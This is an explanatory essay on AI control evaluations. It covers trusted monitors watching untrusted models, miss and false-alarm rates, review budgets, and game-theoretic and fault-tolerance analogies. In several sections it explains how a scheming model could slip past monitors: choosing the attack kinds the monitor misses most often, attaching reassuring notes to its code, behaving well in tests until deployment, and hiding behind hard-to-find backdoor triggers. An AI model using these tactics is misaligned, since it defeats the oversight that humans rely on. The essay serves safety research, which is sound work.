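# The trusted model as a fixed, non-adversarial component in AI control evaluations

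## What a control evaluation measures and what it leaves alone

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that deals with capable models whose intentions nobody can vouch for. A developer who takes this approach surrounds the model with safeguards (other models that read its output, restrictions on what it can access, people who review suspicious cases) rather than trying to prove that it means well. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards hold, on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such evaluations as meant to provide evidence that models could not cause catastrophic harm even if they were scheming to.

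A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. A control evaluation measures a conditional probability. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a textbook section from the French Centre for AI Safety, defines it as the likelihood that a model succeeds in causing harm, given that it is trying its hardest. The evaluators assume the model has bad intentions and don't measure how likely it is to try, so a result of 5% does not mean a 5% chance of disaster.

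Evaluators assume bad intentions in only one model. The safeguards usually include a second, trusted model that reads the first one's output. The evaluators run this second model and count its mistakes, but they don't assume it has bad intentions.

### The parties

The untrusted model is the more capable of the two and does the useful work, such as writing code or running experiments. Its developer does not assume that its intentions are good. A model counts as trusted if the developer judges it very unlikely to be working against its overseers, whatever its skill. UK AISI describes trusted models as generally less capable than their untrusted counterparts. The trusted model acts as the monitor when it reads the untrusted model's outputs and scores each for suspicion.

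The word "trusted" describes the monitor's intentions. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, calls a monitor trustworthy if it is not deliberately trying to betray the people who rely on it. A trusted monitor may still answer dishonestly at times, and it can be gullible, badly trained or not capable enough for the job.

Human reviewers read the outputs that the monitor flags. CeSIA treats their judgement as the most dependable check in the system and also the scarcest, since people can read only a small fraction of what a heavily used model produces. CeSIA calls this fraction the audit budget, and it is one of the tightest constraints on the design.

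The red team, which exists only in the test, consists of the people or systems that choose how the untrusted model behaves while the evaluators watch the safeguards. In an early experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, which CeSIA uses as its illustration, GPT-4 was the untrusted model and GPT-3.5 the trusted one, and GPT-4 also stood in for the human reviewer. Both models are long out of date, but the division of roles has lasted. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, still lists the monitoring of smarter untrusted systems by humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems" as a research frontier.

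Companies already run pipelines roughly like this over the coding agents their own staff use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic version, pieced together from public documents. An automated monitor flags cases, a second stage filters and summarises them, and a small team of people reads a minority of what remains. The paper gives figures for how much reaches human reviewers: roughly thirty summaries a week at Anthropic, and about 1,000 escalations of moderate severity over five months at OpenAI, or a little under fifty a week. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about 50 trajectories a week go to manual review, a trajectory being the record of everything an agent did in one run.

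Unlike in the textbook arrangement, the monitor in these pipelines is often a frontier model itself. A control evaluation with a trusted monitor requires the developer to have grounds for thinking that the particular model used as the monitor is not working against its overseers.

### The rule

The red team decides what the untrusted model does. The monitor runs with the same instructions and threshold it would have in deployment, and the evaluation uses the scores it gives. The red team may not change those scores or stipulate that the monitor misses an attack.

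Evaluators are deliberately pessimistic about the untrusted model. The red team replaces it with a substitute that does its best to cause the harm in question, instead of waiting to see whether the model misbehaves on its own. According to CeSIA, the red team has several advantages over a real model in that position. It can work for weeks on something a deployed model might have to settle in moments, it knows exactly which safeguards it faces, and it can fail and try again, whereas a deployed model might be shut down after its first failure. CeSIA therefore argues that even a human red team probably does at least as well as a scheming model would in use, so the measured chance of success works as an upper bound on the real one.

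CeSIA concedes that this argument depends on the red team being able to draw out abilities comparable to those a scheming model would use, and that the guarantee weakens as models gain abilities the red team fails to draw out. Still, the evaluators are trying to find the worst behaviour they can.

Evaluators take an as-is measurement of the monitor, recording how it behaves on the test inputs without assuming that it could choose to behave worse. They do not search for the worst monitor that could have the same good record, because they have already judged this one very unlikely to be working against them. A control evaluation therefore combines, in a single figure, the result of a determined search for harmful behavior by the untrusted model and a tally of the monitor's observed behavior.

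### Scores, thresholds and errors

To estimate the monitor's error rates, evaluators need a sample of outputs from each of two distributions, labeled by which one they came from. The honest distribution is the range of outputs that the untrusted model produces when it simply does its work, and how likely each one is. The attack distribution is the range of harmful outputs that the red team produces for the test. Evaluators must estimate the error rates in advance because nobody has these labels in daily use.

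The monitor gives every output a suspicion score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. An output that scores at the threshold or higher goes to the reviewers, and everything below it passes. A monitor of this kind can make two sorts of error, and each has its own rate:

*false-alarm rate* = P(score ≥ threshold, given an honest output)

*miss rate* = P(score < threshold, given an attack)

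Here P stands for probability. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor miss fewer attacks but flag more honest work, and raising it does the reverse. The developer usually chooses the threshold based on how much time the reviewers have, since nothing in the monitor itself determines where it should go. If the untrusted model produces N outputs a day and the reviewers can read B of them, the developer can tolerate a false-alarm rate of about B/N and sets the threshold to match. This calculation leaves out attacks because the developer expects them to be rare or absent, so honest outputs fill the queue by themselves.

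A monitor can therefore rate an attack as highly suspicious and still miss it. *Trustworthy and untrustworthy models* gives an example in which the monitor ranks a harmful action among the most suspicious 0.012% of everything it has seen. The company is short of reviewers and looks only at the top 0.01%, so no human reviews the action. It seems harsh to blame the monitor, since a larger review budget would have caught the action, but the evaluation still counts it as a miss. A miss rate describes a monitor at a given threshold, and that threshold depends on how much staff time the company gives to review.

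The figure that the developer finally wants is the escape probability, the chance that an attack passes every check. With one monitor and one round of human review, an attack can escape in two ways. The monitor may fail to flag it, or the monitor may flag it and the reviewer may wave it through. Write m for the miss rate and u for the share of flagged attacks that reviewers fail to recognise. Then

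*escape probability* = m + (1 − m) × u

and if the reviewers recognise every attack they read, u is zero and the escape probability is just m. This is the safety estimate in its simplest form.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's untrusted model produces 10,000 outputs a day, such as proposed changes to the company's software. The monitor checks all of them, but the company's reviewers can read only 100 a day, so the monitor can flag at most 1%.

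To find the threshold, the evaluators collect 1,000 outputs that the model produced while honestly doing its work. The monitor scores them, and the evaluators take the tenth-highest score as the threshold, so 1% of the sample scores at or above it. If outputs in the coming weeks resemble the sample, the monitor will flag about 1% of honest outputs, or about 100 a day. The daily count will vary, mostly between 80 and 120, and the overflow on busy days can be ignored.

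The red team then produces 200 attacks. The monitor scores them and, with the threshold unchanged, flags 190 and misses 10, so the measured miss rate is 10/200, or 5%. Suppose for now that the reviewers recognise every attack they read. The escape probability is then also 5%.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 10,000 | the untrusted model's workload |
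| Review budget | 100 a day | the reviewers' time |
| Threshold | tenth-highest score | 1,000 honest outputs |
| False-alarm rate | about 1% | 10 of 1,000 honest outputs |
| Miss rate | 5% | 10 of 200 attacks |
| Flagged attacks that reviewers fail to recognise | 0% | assumption |
| Escape probability | 5% | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0 |

The company in this example has its reviewers read 700 flagged outputs a week, far more than the fifty or so cases that reach people at Anthropic or OpenAI. The comparison is loose, because a case at those companies is a trajectory, which can hold many outputs, and a filtering stage has already removed most of the false alarms. The example has no such stage. Adding one would reduce the reviewers' work, but it would have its own miss rate and could discard attacks that had been correctly flagged.

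Assuming that the monitor reads every output is also a simplification, though for some systems a small one. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that less than 0.1% of the traffic in OpenAI's scheme goes unmonitored. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes monitors that read everything in one category of traffic but only a sample in others, down to a small fraction of 1%. If the monitor in the example read a random half of the outputs, every attack in the unread half would count as a miss. The escape probability would rise from 5% to 52.5%, even though the monitor would still catch the same share of attacks in the outputs it read.

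The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers recognise every flagged attack. They read about 3,000 flagged outputs a month, and if the untrusted model is honest, every one is a false alarm. UK AISI worries that people find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they review is fine, and that they may not know the code they are checking. If reviewers failed to recognise one flagged attack in ten, the escape probability in the example would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5%, nearly three times the figure in the table. Keeping u at zero isolates the monitor's contribution, but it is not evidence of how well reviewers perform.

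Whether 5% is good or bad depends on what happens after a catch. CeSIA, following Greenblatt and Shlegeris, puts great weight on the first attack that the safeguards stop, because it is hard evidence that the model is working against its developer, who can then withdraw it. Suppose that the company would withdraw the model at once, that review always comes before any damage, and that every attack has the same chance of escaping. Then an attack succeeds before the first catch only if the first one escapes, and the chance of that is 5%, however many more the model had planned. If the company kept using the model after a catch, the chance that at least one attack got through would grow with every attempt. CeSIA offers as a sample target a probability below 0.1% that a model steals data over the whole lifetime of a deployment. If the model does try, the company in the example misses that target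 by a factor of fifty, even with prompt withdrawal.

The 5% has a definite meaning, and a developer could reasonably base a decision on it. But it was measured with a monitor that nobody claims is reliable, under a rule that the red team cannot control the monitor's behaviour. Does that rule account for a monitor that is unreliable without being hostile? The 5% is also only a count of 10 in 200, on attacks that one red team happened to produce. How would the safety estimate change if that rate were wrong?

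## What "fixed" means: the monitor's responses are held constant, its miss rate is not

A control evaluation treats the monitor as fixed in that the red team may not modify it. "Fixed" could apply to at least four things, and one of them, the monitor's miss rate, changes during the test.

| What might be fixed | What it is | Does the rule fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers that the monitor acquired in training | yes |
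| Configuration | its prompt, threshold and tools, and the software and hardware that run it | yes |
| Response function | the probability that the monitor flags an output, for each possible output | yes, provided that nothing unrecorded affects the score |
| Miss rate | the share of attacks that the monitor fails to flag | no |

Fixing the weights is not enough, because two monitors with identical weights can behave quite differently. If the company in the example hired more reviewers and lowered the threshold, the monitor would flag outputs it had let through the week before, with the same weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists many factors besides the weights that can affect a system's behaviour in a test, including the standing instructions, any documents the system can look things up in, the filters around it, the text-generation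 settings, the serving software and the hardware.

The monitor's weights and configuration matter to a control evaluation because together they produce its response function. If the company replaced the monitor with another model that flagged each possible output with the same probability as the old one did, the escape probability would stay the same.

Medical device regulation has a similar concept. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. The definition doesn't require the results to be right. A locked program that misses a tumour in a mammogram will miss it again when given the same image. Similarly, a monitor can have a fixed response function and still perform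 poorly.

### Why the miss rate moves

Write r(x) for the response function, the probability that the monitor flags output x. Write a(x) for the share of the red team's attacks that consist of output x. The miss rate is then

*miss rate* = Σ a(x) × (1 − r(x))

where Σ means adding up over all the attacks. The rule fixes r, but the red team chooses a. The miss rate is thus an average of the monitor's failures, weighted by how often the red team uses each attack, and it can change when the red team changes its attacks. (The false-alarm rate averages r over the honest distribution instead, so the choice of attacks doesn't affect it.)

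In the example, the red team produced 200 attacks and the monitor missed 10, a miss rate of 5%. Suppose that 100 of the attacks were of kind A and 100 of kind B, which might alter different parts of the company's software, and that the monitor missed 2 of kind A and 8 of kind B. The miss rate would have been 2% if the red team had used only kind A, 8% with only kind B, and 6.5% with three attacks of kind B for every one of kind A. The monitor responds to each kind in the same way in all these tests.

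The 5% therefore depends on an arbitrary even split. An untrusted model that was trying to cause harm and knew which kind the monitor missed more often would use kind B every time. Since the red team's job is to find the worst behaviour it can, the evaluators should report 8%. This requires a more pessimistic assumption about the untrusted model but no new assumption about the monitor.

It is less clear how far to take this reasoning. The 8% is itself an average over 100 attacks. If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, then r(x) is 0 for the eight attacks it missed and 1 for the other 92. A red team that submitted only those eight would record a miss rate of 100%.

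Evaluators can reasonably decline to report 100% if the untrusted model couldn't know, in deployment, which attacks of kind B would get through. The 8% describes an attacker that can choose the kind of attack but can only pick at random within that kind. An attacker that knew more about the monitor could pick the attacks more likely to get through, and would face a higher miss rate. The red team may have seen scores that a deployed model would not see, so the evaluators have to decide how much of that information the red team may use. They should state their decision next to the result, because the same monitor's miss rate could otherwise be reported as 5%, 8% or 100%.

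### A player and a chance move

Game theorists draw a game with several moves as a tree. At some branching points, a player chooses the next move, trying to get the best outcome for itself. At others, chance decides, as when a dealer hands out cards. By convention, a fictitious player called "nature" makes these chance moves. It has no stake in the outcome and takes each branch with a stated probability.

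In a control evaluation, the untrusted model is a player and the monitor is a chance move, which has no preferences. The untrusted model can do honest work, attempt an attack of kind A or attempt one of kind B. The monitor misses an attack of kind A with probability 2% and one of kind B with probability 8%. It flags all other attacks. Assuming as before that the reviewers recognise every attack they read, the model's best chance of escaping detection is 8%, by choosing B.

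An older body of theory covers situations with this structure. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace it to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. They start with a statistical test, in which an inspector must decide from imperfect data whether someone has broken a rule, and extend it to a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

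Rothenstein and Zamir describe a version in which a factory manager may or may not pollute a river. An inspector checks at fixed intervals with an imperfect test, which can go wrong because of measurement error, temperature or season. The manager doesn't cause these errors, but a manager who knew that the test worked badly in winter could dump then, and the inspector would miss more violations than the test's average error rate for the year suggests. An attacker that prefers kind B takes advantage of the monitor in the same way.

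The comparison also clarifies the order of moves. Avenhaus and colleagues discuss inspectors who announce their strategy and commit to it. A developer does something similar when it sets the monitor's prompt and threshold, then lets the red team respond with full knowledge of both. The developer can change them after seeing the result, but the changed monitor has a different response function, so the red team has to choose its attacks again.

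If the monitor always gives the same answer to the same input, nothing random happens at the chance move. The 8% then reflects the attacker's uncertainty about that answer, like the odds on the next card from an already shuffled deck.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

In a textbook game, the rules tell every player the probabilities of the chance moves. The evaluators only have estimates from a sample, so they can't be sure which attack is best. The monitor missed 8 attacks of kind B and 2 of kind A, but some of that gap could be luck. If the true miss rate were 5% for both kinds, the worse-looking of the two would still show about six misses in 100 on average. A red team that uses the same data to pick the worst-looking kind and to estimate its miss rate will therefore tend to overstate that rate. It may also have failed to try a third kind that is worse than either, which would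 make its estimate of the worst-case miss rate too low. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

What the untrusted model knows also starts to matter. Suppose the developer is certain that the monitor misses one kind of attack 2% of the time and the other 8% of the time, but doesn't know which is which. If the untrusted model doesn't know either, it can only guess, and its chance of escaping detection is 5%. If it does know, its chance is 8%. Assuming that it knows is the cautious choice, but the developer can't test that assumption by collecting more data on the monitor.

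Game theorists usually represent this sort of ignorance by adding an earlier chance move, an approach that goes back to John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. Here the move would select one of two response functions with equal probability, one in which the monitor's weak spot is A and one in which it is B. The developer can then once again calculate an escape probability. But the probability of one half reflects the developer's beliefs, and someone with other beliefs would get a different answer from the same test. The chance move also links successive attacks, since they all face the same response function, and this matters if the untrusted model can try more than once.

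### Four monitors that may not be fixed

So far the monitor has received an output and returned a score, but real monitors are more complicated. In the hard cases below, whether the response function is fixed depends largely on what the evaluators count as part of its input. If they don't record something that affects the score, its effects will look like changes in the monitor.

A monitor that gives different answers on two runs of the same input is not locked by the FDA's definition. Its response function can still be fixed, because r(x) is the probability that the monitor flags x. If the monitor keeps flagging a certain output seven times in ten, r(x) stays at 0.7 for that output. The evaluators might count 9 misses in one test and 12 in the next without any change in the function.

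Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word every time, does not remove the variation. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge at that setting, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 questions. In a post on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*, quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and colleagues attribute such variation mainly to changes in server load. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other requests are waiting. Batch size can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. That difference can change the verdict when a score is close to the threshold. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, also found verdicts that changed between runs, but did not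 test explanations of this kind and treats them as hypotheses.

For a monitor like this, the evaluators need to record the settings, the number of runs, every score, and how they combine several scores into one decision. They also need to record the server load, or at least confirm that it was typical. If they test on a quiet server and the deployed monitor runs on a busy one, they have averaged over the wrong conditions. Software that gives the same result at every batch size would remove this problem.

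If the monitor also reads the agent's explanation of its code, the untrusted model controls more of what the monitor sees, because it writes both. Suppose the monitor flags a harmful change 98% of the time when the accompanying note is bland, and 90% of the time when it is reassuring. The monitor's response function seems to change if the evaluators count only the code as input, but it is fixed if they count the note as well. The monitor's weakness to reassuring notes is then part of that fixed function.

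Some evidence suggests that wording alone can matter this much. Ayyagari cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that AI safety evaluators changed their verdicts because of superficial features of a text whose substance was the same. The evaluators of a control system should therefore keep a verbatim record of everything the monitor read, and the red team should be free to write the explanations as well as the code. If every attack in a test came with a standard note, the measured miss rate would apply only to attacks with that note.

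Monitors with memory are harder to treat as fixed, because one that keeps notes on earlier cases, or is retrained on them, may score the same output differently at different times. The FDA's paper contrasts locked algorithms with "adaptive" ones, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process and so may return a different result for the same input after an update. Such a monitor's response is not a fixed function of the current output alone, but it can be a fixed function of the current output and all the history before it, if the way the monitor learns from that history stays the same.

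If the monitor had a memory, the evaluators would have to change what they test. In the example they ran 200 attacks. A monitor with a memory that scored them one after another would meet the last attack having just seen 199 others, which might well have made it more suspicious. In deployment it would have seen thousands of honest outputs and perhaps no attacks at all. The evaluators could save the contents of the memory in deployment and restore them before each test case, but their result would then hold only for that state of memory. Or they could test whole sequences of outputs, with the red team choosing every output, because the untrusted model also writes the earlier outputs that the monitor remembers. In the game tree, the player's early moves would then affect the probabilities of later chance moves. Game theory allows for this, but the evaluators would need to run many more tests,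 since each sequence counts as only one.

A provider can change the monitor through a silent update, which *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The response function is then not fixed in any useful sense, because the same model name refers to one function before the update and another after it. In the paper's example from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one model name in its API covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. Those releases were not silent, but a developer that recorded only the name of its monitor could not tell from that record which release it had used. Temperature settings reduce variation within one version, but they do not keep that version in service.

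Even a small or short-lived update can matter. Ristea and Mavroudis recall that a training update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and that OpenAI withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same. If a company had been using GPT-4o as a monitor that week, its earlier test results would have described a different version of the model from the one it was running.

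A developer that runs the monitor on its own machines can prevent most of this. It can store a hash of the weights, a short string calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file does. It also has to store the exact prompt, the threshold, the tools and the versions of the serving software, and check all of these before relying on an old result. A developer that rents its monitor from another company can verify less. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the published evaluation. But they also found a hosting company, Replicate, that identifies each deployed version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so the obstacle is not purely technical.

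Even using a dated version name may not keep the monitor fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code OpenAI returned with each answer to identify the configuration behind it. They counted between 37 and 223 different codes per name, including for names that are supposed to refer to a single dated version. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code means, so many of these changes may not have affected the answers, and an outsider can't tell which ones did.

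A customer can check for changes from outside by resending the same set of inputs from time to time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this with the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which some providers disclose. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the words the model returns, and needs few requests because it concentrates on "border inputs", where a model is close to switching from one answer to another. Such checks can show that the monitor has changed, but they don't measure its miss rate, so after detecting a change the company would have to run the honest sample and the attacks through the monitor again.

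## Why only the untrusted model is assumed to be hostile

Nobody has shown that the untrusted model is hostile, and nobody has shown that the monitor is reliable. Yet evaluators assume the worst of the untrusted model and take the monitor's test results at face value. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. A hostile component can behave well in a test and badly later, so an as-is measurement reveals little about how it will behave in use.
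2. A component with no hostile aim behaves in use as it did in the test.
3. The monitor has no hostile aim.

If all three claims are true, measuring the monitor as it is is enough. The claim about hostile components has good support. The claim about harmless components is false as stated, and the claim about the monitor depends on evidence that is hard to get.

### A clean record does not clear a hostile model

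Suppose evaluators measured the untrusted model as it is, letting it work for a month, and found no attack in 300,000 outputs. An honest model would produce that record, but so would a hostile model waiting for a better moment. The record is therefore evidence against hostility only to the extent that a hostile model would have been likely to attack during the month. Say the developer initially put the chance of hostility at 10%. If a hostile model would have been as certain as an honest one to behave well all month, the chance stays at 10%. If a hostile model would have had a 50% chance of attacking, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of hostility to 0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or 5.3%.

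A hostile model that could tell tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, could choose when to misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this ability in six models using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's comparison of two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

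It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, therefore treats detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

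A hostile model could pass every test without knowing that it was being tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a model that misbehaves only when someone shows it the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone can check such factors by multiplying them, but finding them could take more computing power than the testers have. If so, the testers would never produce the input that triggers the misbehaviour.

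An as-is measurement of the untrusted model is a poor basis for a safety estimate because a hostile model could behave well while waiting for a chance to cause harm. This reasoning doesn't require that current models do so, and nothing here shows that they do.

### A harmless monitor can still change

A monitor with no hostile aim has no motive to do worse after the test, but it still may, because the attacks are different, the servers are busier or the provider has updated it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that training has already made an AI system behave well in common situations, so the models that judge its actions are needed mainly in rare or unfamiliar ones. Evaluators have the fewest test cases for these unfamiliar situations, which is another reason to expect the monitor to do worse there.

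Evaluation awareness isn't limited to hostile models. A monitor with no intent to deceive might still detect that a test attack looks artificial and read it more carefully than it would read a real one. The test would then overstate how well the monitor catches real attacks.

An experiment by Donnelly and colleagues gives some idea of what might lead a model to conclude that it is being evaluated. They trained a model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it judged that it was under evaluation. With no special instructions, it printed the symbol on 90.8% of the questions in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, on 7.7% of ordinary user chats, and on none of the requests in HarmBench, a safety test made up of harmful requests. The model seems to have reacted more to the exam format than to dangerous content. They trained the model specifically to signal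 this, so the rates don't carry over to an ordinary monitor, but a red team still has reason to worry if all its attacks share a recognisable format.

The premise therefore has to be weakened to say that a harmless monitor's errors may depend on its inputs and the conditions it runs in, but not on whether an error would help an attacker. A hostile monitor could choose to miss only the attacks that matter. Evaluators can try to reproduce the inputs and conditions under which a harmless monitor errs, and if they succeed, it will make the same errors again, or make them equally often if chance plays a part.

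With this weaker premise, the argument supports measuring the monitor as is, but only for inputs and conditions like those in the test. The evaluators then have to show that the test was similar enough to real use, as they would even if everyone agreed that the monitor was harmless.

### What could show that the monitor is harmless

The simplest evidence that a trusted model isn't waiting for a chance to deceive is that it lacks the ability to plan and carry out a deception, whatever its goals. This is one reason trusted models are usually less capable, and evaluators can test for the abilities a deception would need. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that awareness of tests appears to grow with model size, which is another reason to prefer small monitors. The evidence from weakness fails if the tests don't bring out everything the model can do. Companies that use a frontier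 model as their monitor, as several now do, mostly can't rely on this evidence.

A long record of good behaviour is weak evidence by itself that the trusted model is safe, just as it is for the untrusted model, because a capable model with hostile aims could behave well to avoid detection. The record is stronger evidence when combined with evidence that the model is weak, because a weak model with hostile aims would probably have slipped up by now. If a developer can no longer claim that the model is weak, the record loses most of its value as evidence.

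Researchers can also look inside the model. This would be the best evidence if the methods were good enough, since it wouldn't depend on how the model chose to behave. Donnelly and colleagues tested such methods on their specially trained model. The printed symbol showed when the model took itself to be under evaluation, and they tried to detect this from its internal activity before the symbol appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens (which translates internal activity into the words it makes more likely), and Activation Oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activity). None worked reliably, even though the researchers describe the setting as easy in several respects. A hidden aim is presumably harder to detect than a model's belief that it is being evaluated.

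This is consistent with the probes that scored above 0.7. Those probes separated one set of prompts from another, which a probe can do without showing whether the model took any particular prompt to be a test.

Finally, a developer can cite how the monitor was trained, on what data, and who has had access to it since. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. If a developer trains a model until a detector no longer finds bad behaviour, the behaviour may be gone, or the model may have learned a form of it that the detector misses, so finding nothing with that detector is poor evidence that the behaviour is gone. The monitor's history also stops being reassuring if someone could have tampered with the monitor, or if the monitor came from the same training process as the model it watches.

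The third premise is a judgement based on this evidence, not a measurement like 10 misses in 200 attacks. The evaluators' interpretation of the measured miss rate is correct only if that judgement is right.

### The cost of trusting neither model

Evaluators could avoid the judgement by assuming that the monitor is hostile too. But a hostile monitor could give any attack a low score, so evaluators could rely only on checks that don't depend on it. At the company in the example, the only such check is the 100 human reviews a day. Without scores, the reviewers could do no better than read 100 of the 10,000 outputs at random, and an attack would have a 99% chance of escaping review.

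That figure would be the same for an excellent monitor and a useless one. It would reflect the company's review budget but wouldn't help the company decide whether to buy a better monitor, lower the threshold or rewrite the prompt. Assuming that only the untrusted model is hostile lets the evaluation inform these decisions, which is the main practical argument for the assumption.

I would not put more weight on this argument than it can bear.

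The monitor could be hostile even though assuming so is inconvenient. If the monitor is hostile, the 5% figure is wrong, though still useful for comparing monitors.

### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

Engineers who design computer systems to keep working when parts fail face a similar choice. They can assume that a failed part stops, which is called a crash fault, or that it may do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different parts of the system. The second kind is called a Byzantine fault, after the story used to analyse it in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982).

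In the story, generals camped around a city must agree by messenger on whether to attack, and some of them may be traitors. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him the order was "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

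A fourth general solves the problem, because the lieutenants can compare three reports and go with the majority. Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals if messages can be faked. For crash faults, *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality* (Powell, 2004) gives the requirement as only k + 1 units to survive k faults. A system that must survive two faults therefore needs three units if broken units stop and seven if they may do anything.

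"The Byzantine Generals Problem" concludes that the only way to reduce the hardware and messages needed to tolerate arbitrary failures is to make assumptions about the type of failure, and that designers can't make them when they need extremely high reliability. Evaluators who trust a monitor reduce their work by making an assumption of this kind. A trusted monitor doesn't exactly match the crash model, in which a failed component stops responding, since it keeps giving verdicts and some of them are wrong. But its errors aren't deliberate, and that alone can make a large difference. In the same paper, a processor that malfunctions at random has only a tiny chance of producing another processor's signature, whereas stopping a malicious one from forging it takes cryptography.

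The comparison also produces an objection to the asymmetry. Engineers often make the Byzantine assumption about parts that nobody suspects of malice. A faulty input device may send a weak signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1, which has the same effect as a treacherous commander. Powell describes GUARDS, a system for space, railways and nuclear propulsion whose designers were concerned with physical faults and design faults. They still allowed for arbitrary failures in the four-unit version. In the two-unit version they assumed that units would only crash, and they used self-checking units to justify that assumption. By that standard, a developer needs evidence about how a monitor fails, as well as confidence that it isn't malicious, before treating it leniently.

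However, a more pessimistic design can be less reliable if the milder assumption is likely enough to hold. In one of Powell's examples, each unit fails on average once in five years and a mission lasts ten hours. Four units designed to survive one arbitrary fault will fail in about 3 of every 10 million missions. Two units designed on the assumption that all faults are crashes will fail in about 1 of every 10 million missions if 99.99% of faults are crashes, because there are fewer units to break. If only 99% are crashes, the two units will fail in about 46 of every 10 million.

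*Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, by Freiling and Armknecht, explains Powell's term "assumption coverage" as the probability that a failed component failed in the way its designers assumed. According to the paper, safety engineers can often measure the failures they assume, such as how frequently a component breaks. In security, an expert usually decides what attacker to assume, often the worst case, and has to keep checking whether the assumption still holds. A control evaluation combines the two approaches, because it measures the monitor's miss rate as a safety engineer would but relies on a security expert's judgement that the monitor is not an attacker.

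### Putting a probability on trust

A developer doesn't have to treat the judgement that a model is trusted as certain. The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer has proposed assigning each model a probability of being trusted. He has also proposed extending worst-case treatment beyond scheming (a model secretly working against its overseers) to other dangers.

In the simplest calculation, the monitor is hostile with probability q and then flags none of the attacks. Otherwise it misses them at the measured rate m. If reviewers recognise every attack they read,

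*escape probability* = (1 − q) × m + q

| Probability that the monitor is hostile | Escape probability at a 5% miss rate | Escape probability at a 0.1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5.95% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.1% |

A 1% chance that the monitor is hostile makes little difference when its miss rate is otherwise 5%, but makes escape eleven times as likely when the miss rate is 0.1%. In the second case, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the monitor is hostile, so improving its detection hardly helps. Even cutting the miss rate to zero would only lower the escape probability from 1.1% to 1%. To meet CeSIA's sample target of less than 0.1%, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the monitor is harmless.

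Reliability engineers have derived the same formula. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who believes, with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure is below y. If the expert can say nothing more, the worst case consistent with that belief is a failure probability of x + y − xy, which is never smaller than x. To claim a failure probability of one in a thousand based on a belief that it is below one in ten thousand, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in that belief.

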